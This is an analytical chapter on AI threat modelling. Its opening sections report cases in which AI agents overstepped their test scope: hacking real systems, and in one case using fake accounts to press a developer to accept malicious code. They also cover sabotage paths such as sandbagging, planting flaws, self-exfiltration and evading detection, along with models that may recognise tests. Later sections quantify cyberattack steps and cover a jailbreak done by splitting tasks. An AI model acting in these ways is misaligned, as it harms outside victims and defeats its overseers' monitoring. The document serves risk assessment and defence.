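In some scenarios, the threat actor is the model itself. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model acting on its own might contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk very low. Anthropic raised this to low in its August 2026 report. That report covers eight paths, which Mowshowitz lists. A model might put too little effort into safety research or tamper with it. It might plant flaws in code, or corrupt training data, to help future models. It might copy itself to outside computers or keep running inside the company without permission. It might also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

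Most of the procedure still works. For example, the outcome might be that a company's safety tests give false reassurance, the actor is a coding agent with a researcher's permissions, and the steps include altering results and hiding the changes. The main difference is in the fourth step, because the AI does all the work and there is no need to ask where it would help. The bottleneck is usually whether it can avoid detection. Anthropic's argument therefore starts with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". A developer can test this by telling a model to complete a hidden task while being monitored.

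An AI system differs from an outside attacker in three ways. It starts inside the defences, because the company has given it access to do its job. It may know what the defences are, since it may have read about them or written their code. And nobody can be sure that it has hostile intentions. The first two are also true of a dishonest employee, so many analysts treat the model as an insider. The EU Code also includes theft or sabotage by a model among the insider threats that a company must guard against.

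#### The 2026 incidents

Several disclosures this year have made the question practical. In July, an OpenAI agent being tested hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), the hack surprised officials, and on 18 August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts from its own records and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions in these cases described a simulation with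 no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet.

A fifth case is harder to explain as a mistake about the setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left the internet connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic had switched off the model's usual cyber safeguards for the exercise, as is standard in such tests.

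#### Arguments for treating the model as an insider

These incidents support modelling the AI system as an insider, because a company would want to stop what the models did regardless of the cause. Malicious code from a fake account puts the developer who receives it in the same danger whether it was written by a spy or by an AI agent trying to finish an exercise. Defences against insiders, such as narrow permissions and a second approval for risky changes, would help in both cases.

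Detection was also slow. Anthropic learned of the January case only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR. Mowshowitz uses the first three cases to question Anthropic's confidence that it would notice a seriously misaligned model. His objection is reasonable, because the models in these cases don't appear to have been hiding their actions, and one that did so deliberately would presumably be harder to catch.

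Another argument for assuming the worst about a model's intentions is that they are hard to test. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two disagree about why newer models behaved better. Better training could explain it, or the newer models might have recognised that they were being tested. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A hostile model would also have a reason to hide its ability, which human volunteers in a biological trial rarely have, so assuming the worst avoids relying on the model's cooperation.

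#### Arguments against

The strongest evidence against assuming hostile intent is that current models mostly seem to be trying to do what people ask. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. In the four cases Anthropic found in its own records, the models were doing the hacking that the exercise called for, but the targets turned out to be real. Anthropic at first told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and did not show misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz, it later retreated from this position.

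The insider model can also lead analysts to the wrong kind of scenario. If they imagine a traitor, they will look for secret plans, and Mowshowitz finds the villainy required by some of Anthropic's eight paths almost cartoonish. He points out that much of the damage at OpenAI was incidental, including the damage to the company's own training process. A model that only pursued its task too hard could cause the same damage without fitting the description of a saboteur.

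Human insiders and AI systems also require different defences. A company can check an employee's background and rely on the fear of prison, neither of which works on a model. But it can read a model's transcripts, test it with the same temptation thousands of times, and retrain it if it fails. A security team that applied its staff programme to models would miss these options, and might restrict a useful agent so heavily that engineers bypassed the restrictions.

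The best approach is probably to give the model an insider's access and knowledge but leave its motive open. For each scenario, analysts can write one version in which the model deliberately works against the company and another in which it causes the same harm while trying to finish a task. The first version tests whether the defences could stop a model that hides what it is doing. The second is more likely with today's models, and hazard analysis can help find it.

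#### METR's review

Anthropic's argument about misalignment relies heavily on its scenarios. One of its eight claims, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is that the eight paths cover enough of the danger for the company to judge the total risk from them. Mowshowitz disagrees and compares the list to a test whose questions the company knew in advance. If the company chose eight dangers and built its defences around them, success against those eight is weak evidence that the defences would stop a ninth. The list would be better evidence if a separate team wrote new scenarios after the defences were in place.

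In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk from the July models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

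The reason for the low rating matters because a rating that depends on limited capabilities will stop being valid as models improve. Anthropic therefore needs to know which new ability would overturn it. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report, without the deeper access that METR received later.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It focuses on "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. Companies are easier to compare on a shared scenario like this than on eight paths that one of them chose for itself.

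### How well the frameworks model threats

Stelling and colleagues assessed the published frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They took 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored every company on each criterion. For each of the 780 scores, they gave quotations from the framework, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

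In an assessment of 12 companies' frameworks, threat modelling counted as part of risk identification, which also covers classifying known risks and searching for unknown ones. The median score for risk identification was 16%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 47%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks cover only fixed categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. This makes even a good scenario less useful, because nobody can tell whether the threshold based on it is strict enough.

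These scores measure what companies have promised in writing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than its framework describes, and that they checked whether commitments were present without judging their quality. Scoring also involves some subjective judgement. A low score therefore does not prove that a company's private threat modelling is poor. The assessment is also a year old and predates Anthropic's third policy and the 2026 risk reports, which contain much more on scenarios.

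### Checking scenarios that companies don't publish

The gap between what companies write privately and what they publish is a problem because an outsider can't tell whether a scenario leaves out an obvious actor or depends on an assumption that is no longer true. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators.

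Companies reply that some of the detail is dangerous or commercially sensitive. In its February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal proprietary information without enough public benefit. It showed the full version to an internal team and other technical staff, and promised to show it to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

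Private review can lead to real criticism. METR (2026) saw confidential material for its May review of Anthropic's previous case on automated research, and initially found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR's access has since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

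The public still has to take much of the result on trust. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Withheld material can change a reader's view. In the October review of misalignment, examples missing from the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

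The companies' reply is convincing for the detailed steps of a biological attack, which nobody should publish, but much weaker for the rest of a scenario. A company could publish the outcome, the type of actor, the main assumptions, the threshold and the test result while keeping the steps private. In the hospital example, outsiders could then object that the group might hire an expert, or that real hospitals don't follow good security practice, without learning anything that would help an extortionist.

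## Estimating which threats and steps matter most

Catalogues and scenarios list more threats than any defender can afford to address. ATT&CK alone has 227 techniques against company networks. MITRE doesn't rank them, and no single ranking would suit every company, because a technique's importance depends on who is attacking, what they want and which defences they will meet. The maturity grades in ATLAS don't show how often attackers succeed with a technique or how much damage they do. A company still has to set priorities, because spreading its budget evenly would treat every technique as equally important, which is almost certainly wrong.

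### The probability that an attack succeeds

An attack that follows a single path succeeds only if every step does. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps, where each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(path) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If attackers can try several independent paths, they fail only if every path fails:

P(any path) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …

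The expected harm, meaning the average over many years if nothing changed, is:

harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × damage per success

Anthropic's score for banned accounts adds its components instead, because Guru and colleagues wanted to choose cases for review and not to estimate harm.

Suppose some criminals want to copy a company's customer records. They have to break into the network (probability 0.5), gain administrator access (0.2), find the records (0.4) and get them out (0.5). Their chance of success is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2%.

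Suppose an AI model can add 40 percentage points to the probability of one step. If it raises the second step from 0.2 to 0.6, the overall chance of success rises to 6%. If it raises the first from 0.5 to 0.9, the overall chance rises only to 3.6%. Analysts look for bottlenecks because the same increase has a larger effect on a step with a low probability. Here, it triples the second step's probability but less than doubles the first's.

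The number of attempts can reverse the order. Suppose the criminals make 50 attempts a year and each success costs the company $1 million. Getting a foothold often starts with deceptive messages to many people. AI makes those messages easy to write, so its help with the first step might also double the number of attempts.

| AI help | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected harm per year |
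|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 2% | $1.0 million |
| With the second step | 50 | 6% | $3.0 million |
| With the first step | 50 | 3.6% | $1.8 million |
| With the first step, and twice the attempts | 100 | 3.6% | $3.6 million |

A second path to the records can change which defence the company should choose. Suppose a supplier also holds a copy, and the criminals have a 4% chance of stealing it. If they try both paths in each attempt, their chance of getting the records is 1 − 0.98 × 0.96, or 5.9%. The company can afford to halve either the probability that an intruder gains an administrator's powers or the chance of theft from the supplier, but not both.

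| Defence | Chance of success without AI | Chance with AI help at the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.9% | 9.8% |
| Protect administrator powers | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| Protect the supplier's copy | 4.0% | 7.9% |

The company should protect the supplier's copy when criminals have no AI, but switch to protecting administrator powers once they have the AI model. The priority changes even though the company's own network stays the same, so a new model is reason enough to redo the calculation.

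Halving the probability of any of the four steps halves the chance of success along that path, so the company should look for the step whose probability it can halve most cheaply. That step isn't always the bottleneck. It may be the last one, if limiting outgoing data costs less than rebuilding the permissions system.

### Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

Because the probabilities of real attacks are unknown, Google DeepMind measured the steps of an attack by their cost instead. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that it could make the expensive stages cheap. They compare their method, which uses a basket of typical attacks, to the way statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods.

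To fill it, they analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of security incidents. They chose seven types of attack that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communication between two parties
- zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker
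- SQL injection, which abuses a website's database
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

Rodriguez and colleagues looked for bottlenecks in Google's incident data, then checked them with a survey about 13 major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, NotPetya and SolarWinds. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what each phase of the kill chain would cost if a typical Google expert repeated the attack without AI. They gave ranges for days of work and for expenses such as hardware. At least two experts worked on each attack, as estimators or reviewers. The researchers priced the time at a salary of $500,000 and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

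| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |

On these figures, an AI model that did half the work of weaponisation would cut the cost of an average attack by about 18%, while one that did all the work of installation would cut it by 3%. The shares are more trustworthy than the dollar amounts. One attack, SolarWinds, raises the average cost of actions on objectives about thirtyfold, from $16,500 to $525,000.

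Cost is also an incomplete measure of difficulty, because a phase that takes an afternoon may still be where most intruders get caught. A typical expert at Google also poorly represents an amateur, who may be unable to write an exploit on any budget. The survey therefore applies better to skilled groups than to beginners, who are the focus of most companies' thresholds.

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges that required the skills behind these bottlenecks. In each challenge, the model could use up to 30 commands to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. It solved 11: both trivial challenges, four of eight easy, four of 28 medium and one of 12 hard. It often got command syntax wrong or kept trying small variations on a generic plan.

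Its success rate was 40% for operational security (staying hidden), 30% for malware development, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. Those percentages fit six successes in 15, three in ten, one in nine and one in 16. The ranking of the skills is therefore uncertain, since one more success would have doubled the rate for exploiting vulnerabilities.

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mostly gave attackers speed and scale, and that other testers had neglected evasion and persistence. They considered these skills most relevant to phases such as installation and command and control. In their survey, those two phases make up less than 10% of the cost of an average attack, so the model's best skill would have saved attackers little money. But it might have helped them a good deal by lowering their chance of getting caught, which the cost figures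 don't measure.

#### Later models on the same challenges

Newer models soon solved nearly all the hard challenges. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 11 out of 12, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten to 200 attempts. This makes sense if attackers can easily retry, but it makes the scores hard to compare directly with Gemini 2.0 Flash's. On two of the 11, the model found an unintended shortcut, though Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them without it.

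Google had expected this and commissioned 13 harder challenges, which simulate whole attacks and cover all seven types. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google decided that the model had passed an early-warning level but not the threshold itself.

A model can score well on single tasks and still score zero on whole attacks, because the probabilities of completing each stage multiply. A model that completes each of four stages 60% of the time will complete all four only 13% of the time. At 90% per stage, it will complete all four 66% of the time. A zero on whole attacks therefore gives a developer little reassurance when scores on individual stages are rising quickly.

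The zero also doesn't measure what a model can do when it works with people, as Claude Code did for GTG-1002 two months before Google's report. The conclusion that AI adds only speed and scale fits the models of early 2025 but not the best current models, such as OpenAI's Astra, which has a Critical rating.

Google uses the cost method in its own risk assessments. Its experts estimate how much of each phase AI could automate, and they use these estimates to interpret a model's test scores. Google doesn't do this for the automation of AI research, because those scenarios are too abstract and have no past cases.

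### SaferAI's risk models

Making an attack cheaper may lead to many additional attacks or none, so the saving doesn't measure harm. SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to estimate harm directly. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models, each for one kind of attacker, target and attack. They describe attackers using a RAND scale that runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the most important operations of the most capable states). The last column of the table shows how expected harm changed when they assumed attackers had the best AI of late 2025.

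| Attacker | Attack | Expected harm with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: an amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing and altered invoices | Higher (the largest rise) |
| OC2: one to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft with bought passwords | Higher |
| OC2 | Theft of passwords for resale | Higher |
| OC3: about ten professionals with up to $1 million | Denial of service | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
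| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| OC4: one class below the top | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Higher |
| OC5: a top-priority state operation | Espionage | Lower |

#### From benchmark scores to probabilities

Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. To estimate that probability, Murray and colleagues went through the 14 tactics then in ATT&CK and kept those whose failure would end the attack. They split some tactics into techniques, and multiplied the techniques' probabilities where attackers need every one. Where attackers can try them all and need only one to succeed, they used the rule for several paths.

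They first estimated each quantity for a world without useful AI, using incident reports, police and government data, and security companies' figures. An expert reviewed each model. They then used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each to estimate what AI would change. Cybench consists of practice hacking challenges, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts to estimate probabilities from AI benchmark scores, using a structured form of questioning called expert elicitation. A typical question was how likely a given attacker would be to carry out a given technique against a given target, with an AI model that could solve Cybench tasks up to a certain difficulty. Of the 43 experts approached, nine agreed to take part. For each question, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence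 that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again.

The scenario of ransomware against a small company required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. The work took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's follow-up post, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

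The estimates go into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. A user sets the benchmark scores. The computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the final estimate is.

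#### Results

With late-2025 AI, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further when Murray and colleagues assumed a model that could solve every benchmark task. None of the four quantities explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the main cause in any of them. Among the tactics, AI helped most with execution (running malicious code), impact (doing the intended damage) and initial access.

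The two falls are partly a product of the method. Claude, in its role as the experts, judged that current tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. It also tended to give narrower ranges than the original data, which matters because a few very high values can raise an average a long way. For quantities with no natural upper limit, the model computes the mean as:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

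Suppose the original range for the number of attacks is 10 to 90, with 20 most likely, which gives a mean of 30. If Claude expects AI to raise the most likely number to 22 but gives a range of only 16 to 28, the mean falls to 22. The expected harm therefore falls even though the most likely number of attacks rises.

Murray and colleagues could compare Claude's estimates with the human experts' on the small-company ransomware scenario. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as Claude's. Most of the nine results could therefore be much too low. A few extreme values also pulled the mean of the humans' results above the middle half of their distribution.

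The follow-up post also shows how AI can change which step is the bottleneck. SaferAI measures each step's share of the total difficulty with logarithms, which turn the product of the probabilities into a sum. In the customer-records example, gaining administrator privileges accounts for 41% of the difficulty without AI. If AI raises that step's probability of success to 0.6, its share falls to 18%, and finding the records becomes the largest obstacle at 33%.

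Similarly, in the ransomware model, attackers without AI find it harder to gain extra privileges than to move between machines, while those with late-2025 AI find moving between machines harder. A company that spent its whole budget on the step that was hardest for attackers last year might therefore find that AI had made a different step the hardest.

### Steps that depend on one another

Analysts who multiply the success rates of related steps as if they were independent get the wrong overall rate. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of passing each of two steps, while the rest have a 10% chance. The average pass rate for each step is 50%, so multiplying suggests that 25% of attackers pass both. The true figure is (0.81 + 0.01) / 2, or 41%, because most of those who pass the first step are skilled. Multiplying can also underestimate attackers' success when defences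 tend to fail together.

Murray and colleagues reply that they ask experts how likely each step is to succeed given that the previous one did. This works if experts answer the question as asked. In the example, 82% of those who pass the first step also pass the second, and 0.5 × 0.82 gives the correct 41%. The estimates also depend on a benchmark score, which partly captures a capable model's tendency to help at every step.

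Neither measure links the four main quantities. If ransomware becomes more profitable, more people will try it, so damage and the number of attackers should rise together. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's modellers agree that treating these quantities as independent is a limitation. They could add a mathematical link, but experts would have to estimate its strength, and poor estimates might do more harm than good. That is a fair reason to keep the basic model simple, though the modellers could at least publish a version with a strong link to show how much the total changes.

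The models also treat each step as either a success or a failure, so they omit cases such as an intruder who gets in but leaves traces that make the next step harder. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave it for future work.

### Missing paths and changing behaviour

In the customer records example, an analyst who overlooked the supplier would have estimated a 2% chance of theft instead of 5.9%. SaferAI's models can also underestimate risk in this way, because each follows one main path. Murray and colleagues accept that nine scenarios can't add up to the world's total cyber risk and that entirely new kinds of attack require another method. If amateurs have never attacked a uranium plant, multiplying the number of past attempts by any factor still gives zero, even if AI makes such attacks possible.

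Attackers also switch methods when defences improve. Suppose AI has raised the criminals' chance of stealing the records from the company's network to 6%, their chance of stealing them through the supplier is still 4%, and they have time to try only one route. They choose the network. If the company halves that chance to 3%, they switch to the supplier, so their chance of success falls only to 4%. SaferAI's models hold defences constant and don't include such reactions.

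Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software. The Frontier Model Forum wants companies to weigh such benefits when they assess cyber risk. Murray and colleagues left defenders' use of AI out of their first models because they expect attackers to adopt it faster. That seems likely for a small water company but much less likely for a large bank, so a single assumption can't suit all nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers can bypass an AI model's safeguards, and suggest multiplying their risk estimates by the probability of a bypass as safeguards improve.

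Fabien, a commenter on the follow-up post, thinks these reactions matter more than the details of any step. Attacks might multiply if they were profitable, or governments might intervene if losses grew too large. He would rather ask experts to estimate the total damage directly, since they can take such reactions into account. SaferAI's modellers concede that using a static model is probably their biggest drawback, but they doubt that experts would give better estimates if asked one broad question, because each might have a different scenario in mind.

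GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports experts' answers to broad questions of this kind about worms, which are malware that spreads by itself. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that AI capable of building such worms was widely available. Their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would reduce the risk most. An estimate of total damage gives a company good reason to test whether its AI can build worms, but it doesn't show which step of an attack to defend against.

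### Benchmarks as a substitute for real attacks

The link between benchmarks and real attacks is probably the weakest part of SaferAI's method. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people, yet phishing shows the largest rise in risk. Some experts told the modellers that the benchmark task they were shown had little to do with the step they had to estimate. Even the ranking of tasks by difficulty is uncertain. Cybench records how quickly the fastest human team solved each task, but for BountyBench the modellers had to combine several rankings made by a language model, following *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

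Murray and colleagues would prefer controlled trials that compare attackers with and without AI. But nobody can run a realistic trial with a foreign intelligence service, and a trial can only measure models that already exist. With a benchmark, experts can estimate the danger from a model that solves harder tasks before anyone has built it, as long as the benchmark still has unsolved tasks. SaferAI is adding other evidence, such as transcripts, incident records and tests on realistic networks, which should help more than another set of benchmark tasks.

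### False precision

A dollar figure can look more certain than it is. Nine experts supplied the human estimates, and some were confident for no apparent reason. Well-calibrated experts should usually give wider ranges when they disagree with the group, but the correlation between disagreement and range width varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert estimated that AI would cut a quantity to a third of its original value, apparently because they had overlooked the original value. SaferAI also has not yet checked its models against real incidents.

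Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that critics can identify which estimates they disagree with. The follow-up post cites the first large study of the probability of nuclear reactor accidents. The US nuclear regulator published that study in 1975 and partly rejected it in 1979. The study found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began with such events.

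The comparison is encouraging but imperfect because attackers, unlike faulty valves, can look for ways around a fix. Fabien adds that agreement on narrow questions can hide disagreement about how to combine the answers. SaferAI's modellers reply that narrow questions are easier to answer and show where the risk comes from, and that older research on elicitation favours such questions. They admit that they may lose this advantage when they combine the answers, and they hope to ask broad questions as well and use those estimates to correct the detailed ones. UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity is also trying the approach. Its paper *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) explores Bayesian networks as a basis for risk thresholds and includes a case study of phishing.

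For now, the models are more useful for ranking threats than for predicting losses, and a ranking is useful only if it stays the same under reasonable changes to the estimates. In the customer records example, AI help with the first step gives an overall 3.6% chance of success. Help with the second step is worse for the company if it raises that step's probability of success above 0.36, because 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.4 × 0.5 is also 3.6%. If the number of attempts stays the same, the company doesn't need to know whether the true probability is 0.5 or 0.7. It can ask its experts whether they are confident that it is above 0.36, and pay for a trial if they aren't.

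## Matching defences to threats

Once a company knows which steps of an attack matter most, it has to check whether anything would stop them. Companies often list their defences by the team or product responsible, which makes it hard to see which attacks they have left open. The gaps are easier to find in a table of attacks and defences, which analysts can build in five steps:

1. Put the techniques from the threat scenarios in the rows.
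2. Put the defences in the columns.
3. In each cell, write whether the defence prevents the technique, detects it or limits the damage. Leave the cell blank if it does none of these.
4. Look for empty rows and for rows with only one defence.
5. For each row with several defences, ask what single event could defeat them all.

### A table for two threats

Suppose a developer is worried about two threats. In the first, criminals steal the weights of its newest model. In the second, they pay for access to the model like any other customer and use it to break into a hospital's network.

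The developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and a classifier (a separate program) checks requests and answers for signs of misuse. The developer also checks customers' identities and bans accounts that break its rules. Inside the company, two people must approve any access to the weights, and hardware limits how much data can leave the storage system. The last defence is patching, which means installing updates that fix known flaws. The developer can patch its own computers but depends on the hospital to patch the hospital's.

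| Technique | Refusal training | Misuse classifier | Identity checks | Account bans | Two-person approval | Cap on outgoing data | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft: break in through a known flaw | | | | | | | Prevents |
| Theft: recruit an employee | | | | | Prevents | | |
| Theft: copy the weights out | | | | | Prevents | Limits | |
| Theft: train an imitation on the model's answers | | Detects | Limits | Limits | | | |
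| Intrusion: research the hospital | | | | | | | |
| Intrusion: write malicious code | Prevents | Detects | Limits | Limits | | | |
| Intrusion: break in through a known flaw | | | | | | | Prevents |

The row for researching the hospital is empty. Someone who asks which software a hospital uses may be a criminal, but is much more likely to be a salesperson or a job applicant, so a defence here would mostly obstruct honest users. The developer can reasonably leave this row empty if the later rows are strong. However, the last row has only one defence, and it depends on the hospital. The developer can still help, for example by giving the makers of hospital software access to a new model before its public release, so that they can look for flaws in their products.

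Two-person approval is the only defence against a recruited employee. It fails if the criminals recruit two people, or if the second person approves requests without reading them. Background checks and monitoring of staff access would give the developer other defences if approval failed.

The defence listed in a filled cell can also be weak. "Patching" might mean installing updates within a day or within a year, and the right deadline depends on the attacker. In its study of protecting model weights, RAND (2024) gives companies two weeks to update staff devices, or a month in difficult cases, if they only need to keep out amateurs. Against criminal syndicates, it allows two days for critical updates to staff devices and seven for production systems. The cell should therefore give the deadline and the attacker the defence is meant to stop.

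"Prevents" is also a weaker claim for AI models than for conventional software. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that programmers can reliably fix. For prompt injection, they can offer only statistical assurance, with a lot of uncertainty. Refusal training has the same limitation, so its cell should contain a measured failure rate.

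### Layers that fail together

How well the four defences against malicious code work together depends on whether they miss the same requests, so that row may be less safe than it looks. Suppose the model's training and the classifier each miss 10% of malicious requests. Out of 1,000 such requests, the model answers 100. If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, it misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of all the requests get past both. If it misses half of those 100, 5% get past both.

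Separate tests of the two defences would not reveal the difference. In the second case, the classifier misses 50 of the 100 requests that the model let through and 50 of the 900 that it refused, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. To detect the difference, the developer has to test the classifier on the requests that the model let through.

Two filters often miss the same requests because they were trained on the same examples or use the same evidence. The espionage group GTG-1002 got past Claude's guardrails partly by splitting its attack into small tasks that looked innocent. A classifier that reads one request at a time could easily make the same mistake as the model. A system that examines all of an account's requests over several weeks is more likely to detect the attack. RAND recommends this kind of monitoring, and also recommends that companies look for unusual patterns across all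 users, in case an attacker spreads the work over many fake accounts.

Identity checks and account bans also share a weakness. An attacker using stolen customer accounts, as the group Storm-2139 did, passes the identity check as somebody else and can switch to another account after a ban.

All four defences in this row work only on the developer's own service. If criminals steal the weights, they can run the model without any of them. The cap on outgoing data therefore helps protect the hospital as well as the developer. But it can't protect the hospital if the criminals can download an equally capable model elsewhere, in which case the hospital has to rely on its own defences.

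#### Adding more layers

A shared weakness also limits what extra layers can achieve. Suppose one attacker in 100 has an administrator's account that can switch off every layer. The other 99 face layers that each independently miss 10% of attacks.

| Layers | Attacks that succeed with no shared weakness | Attacks that succeed with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% |
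| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 1.00% |

Because the layers share a weakness, going from two to eight only halves the attackers' success rate. The company would do better to divide the administrator's powers between several people.

RAND asks for two independent layers against criminal syndicates and insiders, four against most state operations and eight against the most serious ones. It counts layers as independent only if each should stay secure "even if all other layers are completely undermined". Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, the company treats the whole system as having failed. This rule is strict, but a company that responded only once every layer had failed would not know before then how many still worked.

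Buying from different suppliers can remove a shared weakness. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI companies against the most capable states, requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on links between sites. This requirement comes from the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two". Using two devices protects against a flaw in one of them, but not against a corrupt engineer who manages both.

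Some dependencies are harder to see. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell AI chips depends on a protected area in the computer's main processor. An attacker who defeats the processor's protection may therefore defeat the chip's as well, even though the two might look like separate layers on a diagram. The Goldsboro bomb had a similar problem, since the break-up of one aircraft disabled two of its four safety mechanisms.

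### Existing mappings for computer networks

Companies don't have to fill in the whole table themselves, because several organisations have published mappings from attack techniques to defences for ordinary computer networks.

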